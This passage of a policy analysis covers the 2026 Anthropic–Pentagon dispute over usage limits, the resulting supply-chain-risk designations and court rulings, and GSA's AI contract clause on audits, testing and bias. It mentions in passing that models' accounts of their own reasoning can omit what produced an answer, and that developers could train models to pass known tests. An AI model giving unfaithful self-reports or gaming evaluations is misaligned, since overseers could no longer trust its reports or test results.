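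A remote switch also gives an enemy something to attack. It needs a connection from the vendor to the deployed model, and the Pentagon isolates its classified networks partly to prevent such connections. Someone who stole the vendor's credentials, or bribed an employee, might disable every copy at once. A licence file that expires leaves no connection to attack, but every copy could still be disabled by accident if a renewal failed to arrive.

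A vendor that can stop a service overnight can also coerce its customer by asking for a higher price or new terms when the customer is least able to refuse. Another government could also put pressure on the vendor. The Commerce Department's June letter covered foreign nationals outside the United States, which on its face would include officials of allied governments who used those models. A British ministry with excellent relations with Anthropic could still have lost access. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear, and a foreign customer would have had little chance to establish them before losing the service.

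### Who should hold the switch, and on what terms?

The operator should have an immediate way to turn off a malfunctioning system, and a contract can require the agency to keep and test one. Anthropic and the Pentagon nearly agreed on this in their talks, but disagreed over the words "as appropriate". A list of events that require a shutdown would be better than those two words.

Vendors have a much weaker claim to a remote off switch on a military network than to a right not to supply the next version. They would usually be using the switch on the basis of rumour, and the security risk is high. Refusing to supply the next version lets a company stop contributing to something it finds wrong without disabling a tool already in use.

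For a hosted service, a sensible contract would let the vendor suspend service immediately in a security emergency, such as a stolen account, and require notice before any other suspension. The FAR already has standard clauses that let an agency extend some service contracts by up to six months and require up to 90 days of help with the handover. Those clauses cover expiring contracts, so an AI contract would need to require the same help from a vendor that leaves over a disagreement. It could also let the agency keep running the last approved version for a fixed period. The government clearly values such help, since Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months in the same post in which he ordered its designation as a supply chain risk.

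Continuity terms can reduce safety. A model could profile a million people in an afternoon, so a vendor that must give 180 days' notice before cutting off service could not do so in time to prevent it. One compromise is to let the vendor block the disputed use immediately while the rest of the service continues, though the vendor's filters may not detect surveillance.

The contract could instead give the decision to someone who belongs to neither side. It could require the agency to pause a disputed use if its inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to classified files, found a probable breach within, say, ten days. Inspectors general can normally only investigate and recommend, so the duty to pause would have to come from the contract. They are also not fully independent. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

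The most reliable protection against a sudden cut-off is a second approved model from another company. Testing both models and keeping staff familiar with them costs money, but the backup works whether the first vendor objects, goes bankrupt or suffers a cyberattack. It would also let an agency that had lost one vendor over a forbidden use send the same request to the other.

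## What governments do when a vendor refuses their terms

An agency's mildest response to a refusal is to give the work to another company. It doesn't have to accuse the vendor of anything. It can write the disputed term into its next request for bids, and a vendor that won't accept the term loses the sale but keeps its other customers.

An agency that already has a contract with the vendor can end it for convenience and pay for the work done so far. This affects only agreements the agency itself has signed. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude ran through partners such as Palantir, so ending its direct agreement with Anthropic would have left the model running inside those partners' platforms.

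Exclusion also keeps the vendor out of future work. The usual form is debarment, which normally applies across the federal government and requires a cause, such as fraud or a record of very poor performance. Declining to sign a new clause is not among the listed causes. The vendor can contest debarment before the decision becomes final. A supply chain risk designation skips most of this procedure. Just Security describes it as a tailored power to override the Pentagon's usual contracting process and protect its most sensitive systems.

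A government can go further and try to stop other companies from dealing with the vendor, which lawyers call a secondary boycott. An ordinary exclusion requires a firm that builds jet engines to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon, while a secondary boycott would also require it to stop using Claude in its payroll office. If the vendor sells mainly to private firms, a boycott could do far more damage than losing the government as a customer.

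The most severe option is to compel supply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of others when needed for national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime. The milder measures all end the government's use of the vendor's product, whereas compulsion would let the government keep using it without the vendor's conditions.

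It is unsettled whether the act could do this to an AI model. The regulations on defence orders generally let a supplier reject a customer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, but having already negotiated looser terms for government customers would weaken that argument. The two limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon could have used the existing model as it liked without retraining it. Forcing Anthropic's researchers to build a good successor would have been much harder.

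### From the talks to the designations

The dispute began with the GenAI.mil talks in autumn 2025, which narrowed to disagreement over Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Starting December 4, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found the correspondence consistently respectful. In January and February, though, the disagreement reached the press, and both men complained to each other about the coverage.

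On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", without suggesting that the model was unsafe or compromised. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

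Lin later treated the second threat as evidence against the first, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. A supplier could be both, since an unreliable one is most dangerous to a customer that can't do without its product. But the second threat is hard to square with the fear of sabotage that the government later cited, because nobody would want to force a suspected saboteur to supply software for a war.

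Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it got six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

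A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies began to comply that day. State Department staff were told in internal messages to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

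The official justification came after Hegseth's announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated March 2, one business day later. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

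### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review designations under one of the statutes. Anthropic's other claims went to Lin in California.

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation before her. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and allowed it to lawfully switch to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

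In Washington, however, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly. At the argument on May 19, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

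From late March, one designation was suspended and the other was in force. The injunction protected Anthropic's dealings with civilian agencies and with companies that had no military work. It had much less effect inside the Pentagon, which kept removing Claude. The 180 days ended around September 1, before the last classified work had moved.

Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in a final judgment on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25.

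### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The case before Judge Lin involved 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the case before the D.C. Circuit involved 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The statutes' definitions are similar but differ in a few words.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
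| To what end | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, and the information on it |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless national security is urgent |

Lawfare recounts that Congress passed § 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin concluded that the law concerns covert acts. A company that openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly, and the government could not explain why such insistence would lead to secret sabotage. In her view, Anthropic differed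 from other technology suppliers only in having asked questions and argued in public.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition does not use the word "adversary", and its list of acts ends with "manipulate", which can mean either handling something deceitfully or simply controlling how it works. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority, Katsas and Rao, took the broader meaning, under which the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

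Both courts can therefore be right about the statute each was applying. Anthropic could be a "person" who designs a product so that it won't do certain things without being anyone's adversary.

Judge Karen Henderson's dissent adopted the narrower meaning of "manipulate" because the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Another reason to prefer her reading is that "sabotage" and "maliciously" would be almost redundant if any deliberate design choice that denies a function counted as manipulation. The broader reading would also cover a drone maker that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports.

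The majority's reading has some support too. Congress could have repeated "adversary" and "subvert" from the older law but chose not to. An agency head must also find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security, so the drone maker would not automatically be at risk. But this safeguard depends on how closely judges examine the finding, and at the argument Katsas and Rao questioned whether courts could second-guess Hegseth at all.

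In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different sort of threat.

### Did the government punish Anthropic for speaking out?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, even if the company has no right to a contract. The two courts disagreed about whether the government had done so, and the wording of the statutes does not explain why.

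Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the sanctions and, if so, whether the government had shown that it would have imposed them anyway. She found direct evidence of that motive in the government's documents. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

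The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if speech were the problem. Lin saw two separate efforts, with Michael trying to reach a deal by email while Hegseth and Trump made a public example of the company. She thought the Pentagon might well have signed quietly with Anthropic once the punishment was over.

Some of Lin's reasoning is less convincing. The government's lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been sanctioned even if it had signed. But the Pentagon would have had much less reason to suspect a company that had just accepted its terms.

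The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but saw no causal link between them. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," the majority wrote. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Talks continued after Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after he rejected the contract term.

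This timeline shows that the Pentagon could tolerate Amodei's general views. It does less to explain Michael's complaints about how Anthropic publicized this dispute. Amodei refused the term and criticised the demand in the same public statement on February 26, so the dates can't show which provoked the response.

The courts were also judging different acts. Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and a boycott of Anthropic by every military contractor, which are hard to explain as the end of a contract negotiation. The exclusion before the D.C. Circuit covered only the Pentagon's own supply chain and was much closer to an ordinary buying decision. Henderson did not reach the question because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

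Neither court held that a vendor may refuse a term and keep the government's business. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's public statements about the term, but called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A company that refused in private and received the same designation would have a weaker free-speech claim, even in Lin's court.

### Notice and milder measures

Constitutional due process usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a security risk and bars it from contracts. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the § 3252 designation only during the lawsuit. Lin held that earlier notice would have let Anthropic correct the mistake about remote access, and she saw no emergency that justified denying it notice and a chance to respond.

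The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear from Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on June 3. Because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could no longer show that the lack of earlier notice had harmed it.

That answer relies heavily on a late hearing before the same official. Hegseth had ended his February 27 post with "This decision is final." Five weeks before the Anthropic ruling, the D.C. Circuit had decided a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Lin quotes the court's statement in that case that it "cannot presume" an earlier opportunity to respond would have had no effect.

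Both statutes also require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth made that statement, but Lin found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered an alternative. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical, and none contained the discussion of alternatives that § 3252 requires. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead.

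The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer "a clean break" to the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. Those uses are hard to examine when a model is embedded in other companies' products. Lin noted that ordinary debarment already prevents contractors from giving a debarred firm most subcontracts above $45,000. However, that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, and the Pentagon would first have needed a cause for debarment.

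More simply, the Pentagon could have told its prime contractors that, from a certain date, any model they supplied for military work must come with permission for all lawful uses. Claude would not have met that requirement, so the Pentagon could have excluded it without calling Anthropic a security threat. Changing existing contracts would have taken time and perhaps money, but Hegseth had already announced a six-month transition.

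Another vendor might find it harder to get a hearing in court. Lawfare notes that § 3252 limits judicial review when the government restricts disclosure of its determination, but argues that Anthropic had several ways around this limit. The Pentagon filed its whole record publicly in Lin's court. If it had kept the record secret, Anthropic would have had a much harder time exposing the gaps in Michael's memorandum.

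### What the Pentagon may do now

For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment bars it from enforcing the § 3252 designation or the boycott, which the government admitted it had no legal authority to impose. The judgment also covers the civilian agencies that issued orders to stop using Claude under Trump's directive, though any agency may still drop Claude for its own lawful reasons. No court has ruled on the Defense Production Act threat, because the government never carried it out.

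Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, filed on October 13, was still pending in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Morse expects the court to agree, partly because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

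The Ninth Circuit appears not to have decided the government's appeal against the March injunction by early December. Both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Until a higher court intervenes, other vendors have to plan around the September ruling. Henderson described the choice facing whichever company replaced Anthropic as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a computer and communications trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about the uncertainty for contractors.

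Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute takes the other side, but he agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. His objection to a vendor's veto is a good reason for the Pentagon to replace the company, but a weaker reason to give it a legal label that Congress designed with saboteurs in mind.

### What a refusal costs, and whether it prevents the use

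By August 2025 the Pentagon had committed about $2 million under its direct agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The loss Anthropic described was at least a thousand times what the Pentagon had committed.

Most of that loss would have come through other companies. Before the injunction, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The injunction limited the damage, and the government later argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring proved the company had not suffered. Lin gave that argument little weight because the growth came after she had suspended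 the sanctions.

The Pentagon lost much less. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term within hours of the deadline, Google agreed to similar language in April, and by May seven companies had agreed to supply classified networks. Each new agreement weakened Anthropic's bargaining power. The Pentagon ended its seven-month migration with several suppliers that had accepted a general permission Anthropic refused to give.

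A vendor in this position has little reason to hold out alone, because it would lose the revenue and a competitor would do the work anyway. Refusing would make more sense if all the leading developers rejected the same term, but agreeing to do so would risk an antitrust suit. Employees can take sides more freely. In March, after OpenAI had signed and about a month before Google did, a group of employees from the two companies filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

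The government's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model complicates this picture. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. According to news reports from about that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. In late August, Lin wrote that the government was still discussing Mythos with the company "in an array of sensitive contexts".

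NASA's use is consistent with the injunction, which had suspended Trump's order. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the D.C. Circuit had just left the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in force. The reports do not explain how the NSA reconciled its interest with that exclusion. The most likely reason for the interest is that no other company offered an equally good tool. A vendor with a clearly better product can apparently refuse a term and still find government customers, at least for uses it doesn't restrict, but only until a competitor catches up.

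### Does a public refusal set a benchmark?

Even if the government hires another company, a vendor's refusal may influence the terms that other companies get. Anthropic had told the public which two uses it would not allow and why, so anyone could compare a competitor's contract with those limits. The competitor's managers had to explain the difference to their staff and customers.

The best evidence for this effect is the amendment OpenAI obtained on March 2, three days after its first deal. It banned deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from brokers. If thezvi's account of the talks is right, the Pentagon had just refused to make concessions to Anthropic on nearly the same subject.

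The sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic's refusal caused the change. OpenAI's deal might have drawn criticism on its own, and Sam Altman explained the change by saying the company had moved too fast. Amodei's scathing internal memo about the deal is an unlikely cause, because the press published it only on March 4. But few people outside surveillance law had been discussing commercially acquired data before February. Anthropic's public stand made the subject prominent, which probably helped OpenAI's critics ask for something specific.

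The amendment still falls short of what Anthropic wanted, since it covers only intentional surveillance and adds no firmer limit on autonomous weapons.

The benchmark also had less effect on the next large deal. When Google signed in April, its employees and the press knew about Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's amendment. Google's agreement reportedly mentions the same two uses but says only that the technology "should not" be used for them. Public comparison got those uses mentioned in the contract, but the Pentagon did not accept a binding limit on either.

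## Audit, testing and disclosure duties in civilian contracts

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over limits that Anthropic wanted to place on the government. Civilian agencies have put more work into requiring vendors to hand over documents, allow tests and report problems. These terms deal mostly with models that fail or leak data, and do little about an agency that uses a working model for a bad purpose.

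### What an audit right can contain

An audit right lets a customer inspect records, test a system or obtain information to check whether the vendor is keeping its promises. Contracts combine these powers differently, and each power reveals something different about a model.

Disclosing documents is the least expensive of these duties. Large developers usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested a model and what they found, and they hold more detailed results internally. An agency that reads these learns which weaknesses the developer knows about. But the developer chose the tests, and the agency won't learn about a weakness nobody looked for.

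Access to the system can mean sending it prompts, reading its logs or having the model's weights. By sending prompts to the version its staff use, an agency can see the combined effect of the model, the filters and the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see). Logs show how the system behaved in real work. With the weights, specialists could study the model's internals or remove its refusals to find out what it can do without them. Developers almost never give customers the weights of their best models, because anyone who copies the weights has the product.

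Independent tests let the buyer or an outside laboratory choose the questions. Suppose an agency puts 300 typical questions to a benefits chatbot and finds no wrong answers. If the true error rate were one percent, the agency would get this result only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so it can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The same test gives almost no information about a dangerous answer that occurs once in 100,000 questions.

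Incident notices cover problems the agency could not have found itself, such as a break-in at the cloud host, but they depend on the vendor noticing the problem and admitting it.

Contracts less often give agencies the right to publish their findings. Without it, an agency that discovers a serious flaw may have to keep quiet while other agencies buy the same model.

### The White House memoranda

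The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies what their AI contracts must cover. Its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI in general, M-25-22, requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts must also protect the agency from vendor lock-in and let it monitor the system's performance over time. Vendors should give notice before adding new AI features to a product the agency has already bought.

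A companion memorandum, M-25-21, adds duties for "high-impact" AI, roughly systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment. It can hardly do either without information from the vendor, which is the practical reason for many of the disclosure terms.

OMB memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implements President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to large language models (LLMs) and rests on two "unbiased AI principles". A model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and it should be politically neutral. Agencies must make compliance a material condition of the contract. At a minimum, they must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a system card or something similar, guidance for users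 and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can ask for more, such as test results or details of the system prompt, but OMB advises against demanding model weights.

The minimum is modest, because the leading developers already publish most of what it requires. GSA released the first draft of a much more demanding clause on March 6, 2026, five days before the deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies.

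### GSA's clause 552.239-7001

GSA published a revised draft of its AI contract clause on June 17 and issued the final text at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA used a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its codified purchasing rules before finishing formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule.

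GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contains the March text. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compare it with the June text.

| Provision | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Irrevocable, "for any lawful Government purpose" | Irrevocable, but only for the work defined in the contract or order |
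| Precedence | Over the terms of the contractor and its AI suppliers | Over the contractor's policies, terms and commercial agreements |
| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if incidental and free of foreign control; contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models |
| Documentation | On request, existing documents on the model's logic, tests and known biases | The same, but no source code, weights or trade secrets |
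| Testing | At any time, with benchmarks the government may keep secret | The same, but the government must explain itself if it penalises a vendor for bias |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, plus notice of any known breach of the clause |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer fills in |
| Notice before termination for bias | None required by the clause | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem |

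The licence in the March draft mattered most for the argument about vendors' limits. It had the same "any lawful" permission as Google's reported Pentagon deal, and it added that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. An exception meant that vendors did not have to retrain a model or change its weights. They could therefore have kept refusals built in by training, but not those imposed by a separate filter or usage policy.

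Jenner & Block report that the June draft dropped both the broad licence and the rule against refusals. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, agree about the licence but list the rule against refusals among the terms that remained. They are probably mistaken, because Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the rights in the new licence, and no such rule is among them.

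Under the June wording, an agency that places an order for a chatbot to draft letters is licensed to use it only for that work. To analyse purchased location data with the same model, the agency would need an order that covers that analysis. This limits how the agency can use the model, but the agency writes the order and can describe the work broadly.

GSA conceded much less on which terms take precedence. Both drafts treat the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, the highest-ranking part of the contract. The final version expressly overrides terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. But the clause overrides a usage policy only where the two conflict, and fewer conflicts can arise without the rule against refusals. For example, a vendor's ban on using its model to design weapons doesn't contradict a duty to delete government data.

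The March ban on foreign components would have been nearly impossible to obey, because AI developers everywhere use open-source software written by people in many countries. The final clause eases the restriction further by not requiring prime contractors to pass down the foreign-control terms for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Open-weight models, which come without the data and code, are not exempt. The distinction makes sense for security because an outsider can search published training data for signs of tampering, but nobody can yet reliably find a hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights alone.

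### What the agency can learn under the clause

Both drafts cover "existing commercial documentation", so an agency can ask for a test report but can't use this provision to make the developer run a new test. The June exception for trade secrets is reasonable for weights and source code. But a developer might also call its unpublished safety results a trade secret, and the agency would have trouble disputing that without seeing them.

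The drafts also require a record of how the system reached an answer. In the March version, this included a summary of the intermediate steps, the reasons for sending a request to one model rather than another, and links to any sources the system used. A person can check the links, but the summary is harder to trust because a model's account of its own reasoning can leave out what produced the answer.

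The testing right is stronger than the right to documents. The March draft let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor could not substitute results from a different version. The vendor also had to supply the tools for running the tests automatically. Keeping the test questions secret prevents a developer from training its model to pass them, but it also prevents a vendor accused of failing from checking whether the test was any good. The June draft's compromise, disclosure when the government acts on the result, seems about right.

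The clause's incident reporting requirement has a gap because it takes its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which concerns threats to information and computer systems. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) points out that the June draft never defines an incident specific to AI. A contractor has 72 hours to report the theft of an agency's prompts, but on the ordinary reading, no security incident has occurred if a model's output wrongly states that thousands of eligible applicants don't qualify for a benefit.

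Another duty covers part of this gap by requiring the contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful. Because only a change triggers this duty, a developer that finds an old flaw in an unchanged model may not have to tell the agency about it under this provision until the agency asks for a list of known limitations.

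Notice of a change is also of little use without time to test the replacement. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers combine notice with access to the successor model and their own tests, as GSA's clause does. The March draft called for "reasonable effort" to let the agency run old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one.

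The clause lets the agency examine the vendor but makes it harder for the vendor to see what the agency is doing. The June draft required technical controls to keep the contractor's staff, and everyone else in the supply chain, from viewing government data, including prompts and answers, in normal operation. That is good privacy practice, but it could leave a developer about as little able to detect misuse by a civilian agency as Anthropic is on classified networks. The Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether staff may still read material for safety or abuse reviews. The final clause lets hosting, security and support providers access the data as far as the contract work requires, which may not settle whether those reviews are allowed.

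### A 200-person firm and somebody else's model

Most companies that sell AI products to agencies didn't train the underlying models. For example, a 200-person firm might sell an agency a chatbot that answers questions about grant rules, under a $2 million order. The model belongs to a large developer, and the firm accesses it over the internet under standard terms it accepted by ticking a box.

Under the June draft, the firm had 30 days after the award to disclose whether anyone had modified or configured the model to comply with foreign law. A developer that sells in Europe has probably adjusted something for European rules, but the firm has no way of knowing what. The firm also had to show that it had supervised the developer, either by getting the developer to accept the relevant parts of the clause or by obtaining a statement from someone there with the authority to sign. The Coalition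 reports that the big developers don't change their terms or issue statements for one customer's contract. The Coalition represents contractors who want lighter duties, but this claim is credible because a developer with millions of customers has little reason to do legal work for one customer's $2 million order.

The firm would also have had to give the agency 30 days' notice before a material change to the model, but it might learn of the change from the developer's release notes on the day it happened. It would have had to "ensure" that the model followed the unbiased AI principles, although a model's answers depend mostly on its training, which took place before the firm used it.

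So the firm could decline the work, buy the model through a larger company with more bargaining power, or sign a statement it can't check. Signing would expose the firm to liability for a false certification, and the agency would gain almost nothing, since the firm would be repeating what the developer had already published.

The firm can honestly certify the system prompt it wrote, the documents it chose for the chatbot to search, and the results of testing a sample of the answers. It could also rerun the same questions every week, which would catch many of the developer's unannounced changes.

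The final clause eases the burden on a small firm. It requires "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors and lets the contractor rely partly on a record of those efforts. The 72-hour notice requirement now covers only material violations. If the agency terminated the order for cause, the firm's share of decommissioning costs would be capped at 25 percent of the order's value, which here is $500,000, still a large sum for a company of 200 people. The cap would be only 25 cents on a $1 promotional order from one of the largest vendors, like those GSA announced for Claude in 2025.

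The final clause did not solve the problem of the developer's fixed terms. Flow-down now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data, in line with the chip maker Nvidia's comment that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". But a developer that hosts the model receives every prompt, so it still handles the data. If the firm instead ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer would never handle the data and would seem to fall outside the flow-down, but it would also have no duty to tell the firm about a flaw.

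The Coalition's best suggestion is for GSA to negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that accept its terms. GSA already has agreements covering Claude and ChatGPT. A few negotiations would replace hundreds of requests from firms that have no leverage, and the promises would come from the companies that know how the models work.

### Better answers or political control?

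The duty on unbiased AI changed more than any other part of the clause. In March contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to meet the principles, which named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. The June draft removed both the example and the "commercial efforts" qualifier, so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

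Reasonable arguments support terms like these. An agency that asks a model for the history of a programme should get an accurate account, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may not notice a slant. Trump's order cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, which is an error regardless of one's politics. Answers that note conflicts between sources are also more useful to a caseworker than answers that sound certain.

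Compliance with these terms is hard to measure. The Coalition objected that no current model can meet an absolute duty to be truthful, and that "neutral, nonpartisan" has no objective test. An agency can check an answer about a tax filing deadline, but to grade an answer about whether immigration lowers wages, it first has to decide which answers count as neutral. The officials who decide work for an administration with a view on the matter. A later administration could use the same wording to push models the other way.

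*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman responded to the final text with "Hallelujah". She thought the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was, although GSA could not drop it entirely while the executive order stands. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which remains in the clause. She did not know what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, said the final version was better balanced but still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor.

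That room comes partly from the remedies. Trump's order told agencies to charge vendors for decommissioning only after giving them a reasonable period to fix the problem. The March draft left that period out, and the June draft restored it without setting its length. The Coalition suggested 30 or 60 days. The June draft also let the government suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues", whereas the final clause allows suspension "at any time". An official who wanted a vendor to change its model's answers could therefore suspend the model without going through the steps for termination, and a vendor that depended on government sales might give in.

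The accuracy terms could well improve reliability if agencies test against questions with known answers. If agencies also published their neutrality test questions after each round and replaced them with new ones, outsiders could judge whether an agency was measuring bias or creating it, but the clause doesn't require this.

### The European model clauses

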